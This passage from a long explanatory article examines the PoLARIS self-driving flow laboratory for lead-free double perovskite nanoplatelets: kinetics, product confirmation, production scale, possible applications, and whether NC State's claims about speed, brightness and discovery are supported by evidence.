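where the brackets stand for concentrations and k usually rises with temperature. Doubling the amount of A doubles the speed. Unlike a ranking, a correct rate law can predict results in a reactor of a different size, provided that mixing and heating keep up.

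Ramps are well suited to finding rate laws because the shape of the curve depends on which law applies. Suppose a reaction is half complete after one minute. You cannot tell the rate law from that reading alone. If the reaction's speed is proportional to the amount of one remaining precursor, it will be 75% complete after two minutes and 94% after four. If its speed depends on two precursors that started in equal amounts, as in the formula above, it will be 67% complete after two minutes and 80% after four.

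In *‘Batch’ Kinetics in Flow* (2013), Moore and Jensen recorded such curves at several temperatures and fitted a kinetic model to them. The NC State group adapted their calculation. In *Efficient kinetic experiments in continuous flow microreactors* (2018), Aroh and Jensen changed the temperature and the flow at the same time, and needed only two temperature ramps to characterize a reaction in which two organic molecules combine in one step.

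Nanoplatelets are a much harder case because several precursors have to release their elements before crystals can form and grow. Emission and absorption spectra mainly reflect the properties of the crystals, so chemists can learn little from them about how much of each precursor remains. The cadmium selenide ramps also varied only residence time. To compare the reactivity of several precursors, a chemist would have to change the amount of each one separately, for example by repeating the ramp with more silver or less bismuth. Alsaiari suggests ramping concentrations and temperature in future work, but warns that a temperature ramp would heat the reactor unevenly and complicate the matching.

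Even an accurate rate law does not identify the pathway, the sequence of substances that form on the way to the product. A and B might combine directly, or they might quickly form a small amount of an unstable intermediate, which can either turn back into A and B or slowly become the product. Both pathways can have a rate proportional to [A][B], so a chemist could not tell from a perfect fit which one occurs.

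Direct measurements can narrow the possible reasons an ingredient helps, as they did for zinc iodide in the copper experiments. The SHAP ranking suggested that zinc iodide improved the crystals. Zinc might have entered the crystals, or the iodide might have filled gaps on their surfaces. Sadeghi and colleagues mapped the elements in the best crystals and found no zinc. A chemical analysis of the sample detected zinc at less than 1% of the copper content, and this zinc could have been leftover precursor. Zinc is therefore unlikely to be part of the crystals, but these results do not prove that iodide filled the gaps. One test would be to add iodide without zinc and see whether the crystals improve as much.

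A similar ambiguity could arise with double perovskite nanoplatelets. Adding bismuth changed the color of the Brown group's nanoplatelets from blue to yellowish-green. If the emission in a ramp changed in the same way, bismuth might be entering existing crystals late in the reaction, or separate crystals containing bismuth might be forming more slowly and eventually outshining the blue ones.

A chemist could collect liquid at several residence times, cool it quickly to stop the reaction, and map the elements in individual crystals. X-ray diffraction of the same samples could show whether a simpler compound, such as silver chloride, forms first and then disappears. Measuring the elements left in the liquid would show which precursor reacts fastest. Cooling and purification can alter the samples, so X-ray measurements on the moving droplets would be a useful check.

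A substance that appears early may be a by-product, so the chemist would also need to make the suspected intermediate separately, feed it into the reactor with the remaining precursors, and check that it turns into nanoplatelets at least as fast as the full reaction produces them. If blocking its formation also stopped the nanoplatelets from forming, the case for that pathway would be strong.

Abolhasani says PoLARIS builds a map of how chemistry, composition and temperature control a material's performance. A sensitivity analysis could produce such a map. The abstract's claim about reaction pathways needs more evidence than that, and neither the abstract nor the release describes any measurement of intermediates.

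## Confirming the material, producing more and using it

A campaign ends with a recipe and an optical reading taken inside the equipment. Before chemists can call the product a better material, they must make it again, purify it and identify it. NC State does not say which of these steps the PoLARIS team took, but the group's copper iodide work shows what they involve.

### Repeating and purifying

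A repeat is more convincing when the chemist prepares new precursors for it, because repeats from the same syringes share any weighing mistake or spoilage. Alsaiari attributes the scatter between repeated cadmium selenide ramps to precursors that had aged or came from different batches.

The repeat also has to be larger than the original experiment. The copper iodide laboratory used 2 milliliters per recipe, which could yield at most about 4 milligrams of crystals, judging by the precursor concentrations. A 10-microliter droplet of the same mixture would yield about 0.02 milligrams, too little for some of the usual tests. A laboratory that searches with single droplets therefore has to run its best recipe for a while to make enough material to confirm it.

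The collected liquid contains leftover precursors, loose surface molecules and by-products as well as crystals. To purify cadmium selenide, the group added an equal volume of acetone, which makes the crystals clump together, and spun the mixture at 10,000 revolutions per minute for ten minutes. They dispersed the solid in toluene and repeated the wash. Purification can raise the PLQY by removing substances that absorb light without emitting any, or lower it by stripping away surface molecules that cover defects. Anyone building a device therefore needs the PLQY measured after purification.

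Sadeghi and colleagues report that value as about 61% for the best copper iodide crystals, compared with about 17% for the best crystals from the group's 2024 work. They call the new result the highest for lead-free perovskite nanocrystals made in flow.

The comparison is little help in judging the algorithm, because the team had also switched from hot injection to heat-up synthesis and added zinc iodide. Even the least successful of the three later precursor sets gave nearly three times the earlier PLQY.

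### What an emission spectrum leaves out

An emission spectrum comes only from the part of a sample that emits light. A PLQY of 40% could mean that every crystal re-emits 40% of the photons it absorbs, or that half of them re-emit 80% and the rest emit none. Other tests help chemists find out what else is in the sample.

| Test | What it measures | A problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Outline and size of individual crystals | Cubes or fragments among the platelets |
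| Atomic force microscopy, which runs a fine tip over the surface | Thickness | Platelets much thicker than intended |
| X-ray diffraction | Spacing and arrangement of the atoms | A different compound, or a mixture of compounds |
| Elemental mapping | Location of each element in the crystals | Two kinds of crystal instead of one alloy |
| Chemical analysis of a dissolved sample | Total amount of each element | An ingredient that never entered the crystals |

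No single test is enough to confirm the material. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), from Ou Chen's group at Brown, describe an example in *Synthesis of Lead-Free Cs2AgBiX6 (X = Cl, Br, I) Double Perovskite Nanoplatelets*. To make double perovskite nanoplatelets containing both bromine and iodine, they had to keep the final temperature at 100 °C. Above 130 °C, they still got nanoplatelets, but of a layered compound with no silver, which a chemist who checked only the shape could have mistaken for the double perovskite.

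Elemental analysis can also mislead. A sample with nine indium atoms for every bismuth atom could be the intended alloy or a mixture of pure indium crystals and pure bismuth crystals. In their 2023 study of indium–bismuth nanoplatelets, Liu and colleagues mapped the elements in one of the alloys and found indium and bismuth spread evenly through each platelet. X-ray diffraction supported this. As smaller indium ions replaced bismuth, the crystal's repeating unit shrank gradually from 10.7 to 10.5 ångströms (tenths of a nanometer), whereas a mixture would have shown both spacings.

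Diffraction can also provide evidence about thickness. In 2021, the Brown group took samples during the reaction. At room temperature, the diffraction pattern matched the double perovskite but lacked every peak related to the thickness direction. The group concluded that the first sheets were only half a repeating unit thick. The missing peaks appeared when the mixture was hotter, and the finished platelets were 3.6 to 6.0 nanometers thick, as measured by atomic force microscopy. Their widths varied much more, averaging 180 nanometers with a standard deviation of 130 nanometers.

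The copper iodide product passed most of its checks. Its diffraction pattern matched Cs₃Cu₂I₅ but also had a few small extra peaks, which Sadeghi and colleagues think may come from imperfect purification. If so, the 61% efficiency was measured on crystals containing some impurity, and the pure crystals may be more efficient.

### How much a small reactor can make

The switch to continuous production that NC State describes is simple in principle for a flow system. The computer keeps the pumps and heaters at the settings for the best recipe, and someone collects the liquid.

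The group has done this with cadmium selenide. Alsaiari describes a 50-minute production run of quantum dots that emitted at 580 nanometers. The emission stayed within 0.35% of the target, or about 2 nanometers. The standard deviation was below 0.2% for the wavelength and below 3% for the width of the emission peak. The group also made dots of three other colors. Alsaiari says the process, from the first samples to production, can fit into one day.

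These figures make NC State's claim plausible, but they concern color. Alsaiari gives no PLQY for the run, and crystals can lose brightness while their color stays the same. For a product chosen for its brightness, the equipment would have to track the PLQY proxy throughout production, and someone would have to check samples from the beginning and end on a benchtop instrument.

The quantities were also small. The thesis shows 20-milliliter samples of quantum dots. The cadmium and selenium solutions each contained 20 millimoles per liter, so a sample could hold at most 38 milligrams of cadmium selenide, and less if the pumps added solvent.

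The estimate for the copper iodide laboratory is similar. At 0.72 milliliters per minute, about 43 milliliters of fluid leave the reactor each hour. A third of that is oil, which leaves 29 milliliters of precursor mixture, most of it solvent. Iodide limits the yield, because Cs₃Cu₂I₅ needs five iodide ions for every two copper ions. Copper iodide supplies two of the five, and zinc iodide must supply the other three. With the most concentrated set of precursors, the highest possible yield comes from a mixture of about 46% copper solution, 46% zinc solution and 8% cesium solution. If all the copper and iodide in it ended up in crystals, the reactor would make about 54 milligrams per hour. The brightest recipe might make less, and purification would lose some of the product.

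At that rate, the 50-milliliter copper and zinc syringes would be empty in less than four hours, so longer production would require refills or larger containers. Still, 54 milligrams spread without waste into a film 100 nanometers thick would cover about 1,200 square centimeters, enough for many test devices.

Other laboratories have achieved much higher production rates. Huang and colleagues report 0.8 grams per hour from each droplet channel, about 15 times the copper iodide estimate. *AI-Guided Room-Temperature Synthesis Scales Perovskite Nanocrystals For 19% Efficient Solar Cells* (Chandrashekar, 2026) describes a continuous-flow process that produced nearly 13 grams in one hour. The copper iodide reactor would need at least ten days to make that much. Chandrashekar's article is a news report based on an unedited version of an accepted paper.

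Both faster processes make nanocrystals containing lead, so their rates may not apply to double perovskites. The nanocrystals in Chandrashekar's example also form at room temperature, whereas PoLARIS has to heat its droplets.

### Why a bigger tube may not work

A wider reactor can make more material, but the precursors mix more slowly in it. Huang and colleagues explain the problem with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast the precursors react with how fast they mix. When the number is above 1, crystals form before the liquid is uniform. When the researchers made lead perovskites in flasks, widening the flask from 8 to 55 millimeters raised the number from 0.9 to 3.5, and the PLQY fell from about 90% to 60%. They calculated that mixing took more than 2.5 seconds in a 20-millimeter flask but 0.032 seconds in a droplet.

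In heat-up synthesis, the precursors can mix before they react, so heating is a bigger concern than mixing. The time heat takes to spread through a liquid rises roughly with the square of the distance. A tube twice as wide could carry four times as much liquid at the same speed, but the center would take about four times as long to warm. The best recipe from the narrow tube might therefore produce different crystals in the wider one.

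Chemists can instead run the same tube for longer, or many tubes side by side. Making the same 13 grams in an hour would take about 16 of Huang and colleagues' channels, or 240 copper iodide reactors. Every tube would need the same flow and temperature, because a blocked or cooler one would add poor crystals to the collected product.

A more concentrated mixture would raise output without extra tubes, if the precursors stayed dissolved. But changing the concentration could also change the crystals, and the team might have to search for a new recipe.

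In continuous production, the first crystals to leave the reactor sit in the collection bottle much longer than the last. In the unpurified liquid, small crystals can dissolve and their material can add to larger ones, a process called Ostwald ripening. Huang and colleagues say that unpurified lead perovskites normally require purification within minutes, which is hard to do droplet by droplet. They used surface molecules that bind to the crystals strongly enough to slow the ripening. Another option is to add a liquid such as acetone at the outlet to make the crystals settle.

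It is unknown how quickly the PoLARIS nanoplatelets change in their original liquid. If they are stable for a day, a chemist can collect them overnight and purify the whole batch in the morning. But if they last only minutes, the laboratory needs automated purification before it can produce them continuously.

### Making fuel with light

NC State reports no test of the nanoplatelets in solar fuel production or photodetectors, the two uses it names. In 2021, the Brown group tested a related material, Cs₂AgBiBr₆ nanoplatelets, for fuel production. They put the nanoplatelets in ethyl acetate, a common solvent, with dissolved carbon dioxide and shone visible light on them. The carbon dioxide took up some of the electrons excited by the light and turned into carbon monoxide and methane.

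Over six hours, the reaction used 255.4 micromoles of electrons per gram of nanoplatelets, compared with 30.8 per gram of nanocubes. This roughly eightfold gain is good evidence that shape matters. Liu and colleagues think charges travel farther within a flat crystal and so reach the surface more easily.

The absolute output was tiny. If all those electrons had gone into making carbon monoxide, which takes two per molecule, a gram of nanoplatelets would have produced about 3.6 milligrams of the gas in six hours. The external quantum efficiency, the share of incoming photons that led to a useful electron, averaged 0.035%. Production also slowed during the experiment, possibly because something built up on the crystals' surfaces.

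The group ran controls to find out where the products came from. Without light or without nanoplatelets, output fell more than a hundredfold. With nitrogen in place of carbon dioxide, they found no methane but still a little carbon monoxide, so some of the carbon monoxide probably came from the solvent, ethyl acetate. The solvent also filled the holes that the electrons left behind, so the reaction consumed it as well as carbon dioxide. A practical solar fuel process would need a cheaper source of electrons, ideally water.

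The output was also small relative to the amount of catalyst. A gram of Cs₂AgBiBr₆ contains about 940 micromoles of silver, so the reaction used only about one electron for every four silver ions. A catalyst should drive a reaction many times over without being used up, and a total this low cannot show that the crystals did so. They kept their structure and shape, which makes it less likely that they were consumed as fuel, but a much longer run would be better evidence.

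### Lamps and displays

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are a more natural use for bright nanoplatelets. In 2023, the Brown group built one from their best indium–bismuth alloy, with layers on either side to deliver electrons and holes. It lit up at 5.5 volts, about half the voltage that earlier double perovskite LEDs needed. Its maximum luminance was 58 candelas per square meter, while laptop screens typically reach a few hundred.

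The LED's peak efficiency was 0.013 candelas per ampere. To reach 58 candelas per square meter, it needed at least 0.45 amperes per square centimeter, a very large current for so little light. Its external quantum efficiency, the number of photons that escape per electron supplied, was about 0.01%, or one photon for every 10,000 electrons.

In solution, the same nanoplatelets had a PLQY of 40%. If a better recipe raised that to 100% and nothing else changed, the LED would be at most two and a half times as efficient, at about 0.025%. Most of the loss must therefore occur elsewhere. For example, electrons and holes may pass through the device without meeting in a nanoplatelet, and some of the light stays trapped inside. The organic molecules that protect the crystals' surfaces also make it harder for current to enter. Searching for the highest PLQY does not address any of these problems.

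PLQY matters more directly when another light source supplies the light and the crystals only change its color. Huang and colleagues used their lead-based crystals this way in the backlight of a 7-inch display, where a blue LED excited green and red crystals. Most double perovskite nanoplatelets emit a broad range of wavelengths, so they would suit white lamps better than displays. The Brown group's best alloy absorbs mainly ultraviolet light, so it would need an ultraviolet LED instead of a blue one.

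### Detecting light

Of the possible uses for bright nanoplatelets, photodetectors, which turn light into an electric current, have the least evidence behind them. The Brown group built no detector in either study. In 2021, the group listed ultraviolet and X-ray detectors among the uses of double perovskite nanocrystals, but both studies it cited used large single crystals, Cs₂AgInCl₆ in one and Cs₂AgBiBr₆ in the other.

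Charges can travel through one continuous structure in a single crystal, but in a film of nanoplatelets they have to cross from one platelet to the next. The surface molecules on the Brown group's 2023 nanoplatelets added about 1.5 nanometers to a crystal 3.6 nanometers thick, so a charge moving up through a stack would meet an organic barrier every few nanometers. The thin Cs₂AgBiBr₆ crystals in existing photodetectors are closer in shape to nanoplatelets but barely emit light.

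A direct test would be to build otherwise identical detectors from the brightest PoLARIS nanoplatelets and from a dimmer batch, then compare their currents in light and in darkness. If the brighter batch gave no more current, PLQY would be the wrong objective for finding detector materials.

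## Judging the headline claims

NC State says in its headline that PoLARIS discovers brighter lead-free nanomaterials in 12 hours, and further down it calls them "best-in-class". These claims about speed, brightness, rank and novelty each need their own evidence, because a laboratory could run 120 experiments in 12 hours and still find only mediocre crystals.

### What the 12 hours cover

The claim about speed is the easiest to accept. Twelve hours works out to six minutes per experiment, and the group's copper iodide laboratory took only three to five minutes to pump the liquid for one recipe. Twelve hours is therefore a plausible length for the campaign, and a time-stamped log of the experiments would be enough to verify it.

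The 12 hours exclude much of the work. Beforehand, people had to build and test the equipment, choose and prepare the precursors, and find limits within which the chemistry worked. They may also have run earlier campaigns that failed. Afterwards, someone had to purify and identify the best crystals. NC State doesn't report how long any of this took. Adesiji and colleagues note that published comparisons often leave out the experiments needed to set the limits or develop the laboratory.

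Preparing a laboratory can take far longer than running it. Adding a new kind of experiment still requires specialists who can connect instruments and write software, according to *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Even moving a piece of equipment can make a working procedure unreliable.

How much the preparation time matters depends on how often the team uses the laboratory. If the preparation took six months, for example, the one 12-hour campaign that NC State describes would have required about six months of work. If the team went on to run 100 campaigns, the preparation would average less than two days per campaign.

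### The comparison with years of human work

NC State contrasts the 12 hours with human-led research, which it says can take years to find a handful of promising materials. Those years normally include choosing the elements, working out a first recipe and confirming the product. The PoLARIS researchers had chosen the precursors before the 12 hours began. In a fair comparison, a chemist would get the same precursors, limits and starting data, and would work until the crystals were as bright as the best from PoLARIS.

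NC State reports no such test. The team behind an automated catalyst laboratory, described below, estimated that testing its 1,200 recipes by hand would have taken at least 600 days, or about two recipes a day. At that rate, a chemist would need roughly 60 days for 120 recipes.

The estimate rises from 60 days to more than a year only if it includes the algorithm's speed-up as well. At the typical published speed-up of six, PoLARIS's 120 experiments would replace 720 random ones, which would take a chemist 360 working days, or almost a year and a half. But this assumes that the chemist picks recipes at random.

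Direct comparisons with people are rare. Only two of the 33 speed-ups that Adesiji and colleagues list use a human as the reference. In one, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and a guided search needed ten. In the other, a search for liquids that conduct ions well, even random choices beat the human by a factor of 1.3. Both studies count experiments, so they leave out the time automation saves on each.

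That time probably accounts for most of PoLARIS's speed. If the same equipment had run 120 randomly chosen recipes, the campaign would still have taken about 12 hours. The figure therefore reflects the speed of the reactor and its instruments. Judging the AI's contribution would require comparing different ways of choosing recipes.

### Experiments per hour

Volk and Abolhasani ask researchers to report both theoretical throughput, the maximum rate at which a laboratory could complete experiments, and demonstrated throughput, the rate it achieved in a real study. One of their droplet systems could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but it took about 100 when they studied longer reaction times.

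PoLARIS has demonstrated a rate of ten experiments an hour. For Rainbow, the multi-robot laboratory from the same group, NC State's release gives only a maximum of 1,000 experiments a day. Rainbow runs up to 96 small reactions side by side, so to complete 1,000 in a day it would have to finish a full batch about every 2.3 hours, including preparation and measurement. It is unclear from the release how often Rainbow has kept up that pace.

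The catalyst laboratory is much slower. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more interpretable* (2026) describes a search for coatings that help electricity split hydrogen from water. The algorithm could vary 12 settings: the concentrations of ten elements, and the voltage and time used to deposit the coating. The equipment tested about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours. Each recipe took about two and a half hours, including mixing the precursors, depositing and testing the coating, and cleaning the electrode.

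| Laboratory | Experiments per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | up to 42 | Stated maximum |
| PoLARIS | 10 | 120 experiments in 12 hours |
| Catalyst laboratory | 0.4 | About 1,200 experiments in about 3,000 hours |

PoLARIS was 25 times as fast as the catalyst laboratory, but what PoLARIS measured was further from the final use. It measured only brightness in a droplet, while the catalyst laboratory measured the extra voltage each coating needed to produce hydrogen, which matters to a user of the catalyst.

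The catalyst team also reported work that a headline about a single campaign would have left out. The team trained the model on about 600 experiments before starting the guided search. It then ran five campaigns of 120 experiments each, using 60 to find a promising region and 60 to refine it. Afterward, it retested four of the resulting recipes by hand, along with platinum for comparison.

The campaigns led to more than one material. Three of the four retested recipes gave coatings rich in iron, cobalt, phosphorus and oxygen, and the fourth gave one rich in nickel, phosphorus, copper and oxygen. PoLARIS ran a single campaign, also of 120 experiments. If its search space has several good regions too, a second campaign could end at a different recipe, perhaps one that makes a brighter material.

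High throughput does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn much during a campaign. To test their system, Bai and colleagues made cadmium sulfide quantum dots in a 96-well plate and watched them grow for eight hours. That is one well every five minutes on average, slightly faster than PoLARIS, not counting the time spent preparing the plate. But the system had to choose the contents of every well before any results were available, so it could not use results from one well to improve the next, whereas PoLARIS could adjust its recipes during the campaign.

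*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a laboratory has to run more experiments per unit of time, get more information from each experiment, and convert data into knowledge more effectively. The 12-hour figure concerns only the first of these.

### Speed-up over another strategy

Researchers have two common ways to measure what an algorithm contributes. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed to reach the same result:

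acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference strategy / experiments needed by the guided search.

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = best result of the guided search / best result of the reference strategy.

Suppose a guided search reaches a PLQY of 40% after 20 experiments, while a random search reaches 25% after 20 experiments and 40% after 120. The acceleration factor is 6 (120/20) and the enhancement factor is 1.6 (40%/25%). Both factors describe the same two searches, but "six times faster" sounds more impressive in a headline.

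The acceleration factor also depends on the chosen target. Adesiji and colleagues give two values for a project to find tough 3D-printed structures. The guided search was 18 times as fast when the target was the best result from a fixed grid, and 56 times as fast when it was the best result the guided search itself had found within a time budget.

Many published speed-ups are also partly hypothetical. Only seven of the 33 that Adesiji and colleagues list come from real experiments run for the comparison. In most of the others, the algorithm searched a table of old results, or a model built from them, as if it were running new experiments. This lets researchers repeat a search hundreds of times without new lab work, but the algorithm can't choose a recipe that is missing from the table, and the tests leave out equipment failures.

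In most studies that compare the measured property itself, the enhancement factor is between 1 and 2. The group's copper iodide laboratory had an enhancement factor of 1.8, near the top of that range. Its acceleration factor is unknown because the random search never reached the guided search's best result.

In all three copper campaigns, the best of the 76 samples was among the 16 chosen by the algorithm. If the algorithm had picked at random, this would have happened about 21% of the time in any one campaign, and less than 1% of the time in all three. This is fairly strong evidence that the group's algorithm was useful for that chemistry. The same check on PoLARIS would need only the number of starting samples and the best sample's position in the sequence.

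### What the group asks others to report

The group behind PoLARIS has argued for reporting such comparisons. When Volk and Abolhasani published their metrics in 2024, Abolhasani told NC State that researchers should test a laboratory and its algorithm against a baseline such as random sampling. The table compares their metrics with what NC State reports about PoLARIS.

| Metric | What Volk and Abolhasani ask for | What NC State gives for PoLARIS |
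|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | The part people play during the experiments | An algorithm chooses the experiments in a closed loop |
| Operational lifetime | Running time with and without human help | One 12-hour campaign; no statement about help |
| Throughput | Demonstrated and theoretical rates | 120 experiments in 12 hours; no maximum |
| Precision | Scatter of repeated experiments | No figure |
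| Material use | Amount per experiment, with hazardous and valuable materials listed separately | "Less material"; no amount |
| Accessible recipes | Lowest and highest value of each setting | "Billions" of recipes; no ranges |
| Optimization efficiency | Comparison with another strategy, and of the best result with the best published ones | "Best-in-class"; no comparison |

The missing details limit what a reader of the release can conclude, but they aren't evidence of a weak study, because press releases rarely go into such technical detail.

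Research articles often have similar gaps. Volk and Abolhasani surveyed 17 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that 65% did not compare their algorithm with any other, in real experiments or simulations, and 71% gave no figure for precision.

Without that figure, a high throughput can be misleading. Volk and Abolhasani ran simulations with six settings and random errors of increasing size, and concluded that running more experiments often cannot compensate for noisy ones.

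The amount of material used per experiment affects cost and waste. It also affects safety, because a leak from a small reactor is easier to contain. The laboratories in the survey that used the least material needed 0.06 to 0.2 milliliters per sample. With one droplet per recipe, PoLARIS may have needed even less, though a full count would include any liquid pumped between recipes.

### Brighter than what?

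NC State says that PoLARIS "improved the brightness" during the campaign, which most naturally means that the best sample was brighter than the early ones. That is very likely true, but almost any search would achieve it. If someone tests 120 recipes in random order, the first has only a 1 in 120 chance of being the best.

A reader would learn more from the size of the improvement, but only if the starting point is also known. A tenfold rise in PLQY from 2% to 20% still leaves a dim material, while a 1.5-fold rise from 60% to 90% produces an excellent one. A team can also make its improvement look larger by starting from poor recipes.

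To support the claim, the researchers would need to report the PLQY of the best starting sample and the final one, both measured on a benchtop instrument after purification. Repeating each synthesis a few times would show whether the difference is larger than the noise. It would also help to know the PLQY of crystals made by hand from the same precursors. If the Brown group had already reached the same PLQY in a flask, PoLARIS would have matched a known result in a new kind of reactor.

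### Best in which class?

"Best-in-class" is a claim about other people's materials as well. Whether it is true depends on how one defines the class.

| Class | PLQY to beat |
|---|---|
| The 120 samples in the campaign | That of the other 119, so the claim is true by definition |
| Lead-free perovskite nanocrystals made in flow | About 61%, for the copper iodide crystals |
| Nanoplatelets containing only cesium, silver, indium, bismuth and chlorine | About 40%, from the Brown group's work in 2023 |
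| Double perovskite nanoplatelets made by any method | Close to 100%, reported in 2023 |

The last row is the hardest for PoLARIS to beat. PLQY does not normally exceed 100%, so a new nanoplatelet could equal the 2023 result but hardly improve on it. If NC State means all double perovskite nanoplatelets and ranks them by PLQY, it could reasonably claim a tie at best.

The claim is much easier to believe if it applies to a narrower class. A PoLARIS crystal with a PLQY of 65% would beat the flow record that Sadeghi and colleagues reported but fall far short of the best nanoplatelets made in flasks. PoLARIS may also be the first self-driving laboratory to make double perovskite nanoplatelets. If so, its best sample would be the best from any self-driving laboratory, whatever its PLQY.

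The class could also depend on color, because a PLQY of 50% might be a record for one color and ordinary for another. Rainbow's objective included a target emission energy, a narrow emission band and a high PLQY, so its users could compare crystals that emit the same color. NC State doesn't say what color the PoLARIS nanoplatelets emit.

Excluding lead removes some strong competitors from the comparison. *Autonomous robotic exploration of deep-blue perovskite NCs achieving near-unity PLQY* describes a robot that can make more than 200 formulations a day. It searched for lead-based nanocrystals that emit deep blue light, a particularly difficult color for perovskite lamps, and reached a PLQY near 100%, as the title indicates. A self-driving laboratory can therefore find extremely efficient crystals, but this one had an easier starting material than PoLARIS did.

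The phrase "best-in-class" appears in the release but not in the abstract, where the researchers describe "rapid data-driven optimization" of the nanoplatelets. Until they report a PLQY and name the competing materials, readers should take "best-in-class" to mean the campaign's best result, not a world record.

### What counts as a discovery

A chemist can discover a new compound, with a structure or combination of elements that nobody has reported. A more modest discovery is a new composition within a known family, such as an alloy with 87% indium when earlier chemists had tried only 80% and 90%. A chemist can also find a better recipe for a known crystal, perhaps by heating it longer.

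PoLARIS most clearly fits the last description. Abolhasani says it found "a better recipe". An entirely new type of compound was unlikely, because people had chosen the precursors. A new composition is possible, but chemists would have to measure the elements in the purified crystals and compare the result with published compositions to find out.

A better recipe can be more useful than a new compound that nobody can make efficiently. But readers can easily take "discovers" in a headline to mean that the material did not exist before, which is a much harder claim to prove.

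In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days, without people running the experiments. According to Sisson, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

The paper's title appears to have changed too. The original included the phrase "accelerated synthesis of novel materials", but *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) cites it with "inorganic" in place of "novel". If the correction made this change, it removed the title's claim of novelty but kept its claim of speed.

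The critics' two questions require different evidence. To tell whether a material is new, researchers have to search the literature as well as their own database, because other chemists may already have made it. They also have to identify the product correctly to tell whether the data support the claim. An automated program may match an X-ray pattern to the intended compound when a known compound, or a mixture of several, would fit equally well.

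The second problem can be subtle in double perovskites. In Cs₂AgInCl₆, silver and indium should alternate through the crystal. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the silver and indium ions have 46 electrons each, so an ordinary X-ray measurement gives only weak evidence that the metals alternate rather than being arranged randomly. To claim a new ordered compound of this kind, a chemist would need a method that distinguishes the two metals better.

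These objections apply less to PoLARIS than to the A-Lab, provided that the claim is only that it found a better recipe. The crystals then don't have to be new, but they do have to be double perovskite nanoplatelets, which the team could confirm only with X-ray diffraction and the other identification tests.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, yet people still have to verify and interpret the results. If a laboratory identifies its samples badly, making more of them each day can also lead to more mistakes.

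### Checks by other laboratories

NC State's release quotes only Abolhasani, and no independent replication of PoLARIS seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Seven months is a short time for other chemists to repeat such work, especially if they have to build similar equipment, so the lack of a replication is weak evidence against the result. Still, the claims depend on the team's own measurements.

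Another laboratory could start checking the claims without a robot. If the team sent it some of the best nanoplatelets, it could measure their PLQY and composition within days, which would test the brightness claim but not the recipe. A chemist could then try the recipe in a small flask, but a failure there would not prove the recipe wrong, because a flask heats more slowly and might produce different crystals. A simple flow reactor with the same tube width and heating time would be a fairer test.

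Testing the algorithm would require new experiments, ideally several campaigns on the same equipment, some guided by the algorithm and some random, each with fresh precursors and different starting samples. At 12 hours each, three guided and three random campaigns would take 72 hours of running time. If the guided campaigns consistently found brighter crystals, the team would have good evidence that the algorithm helped.

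Better reporting could answer some questions without new experiments. *Return on Experiment* proposes a minimum standard under which researchers would state how the algorithm selected experiments and which resources they counted. They would also get credit for failed experiments that gave the algorithm useful information. If the PoLARIS team published all 120 recipes and readings in order, with the starting samples marked, other researchers could check how much the guided search improved on those samples and whether the best reading stood out from the noise.
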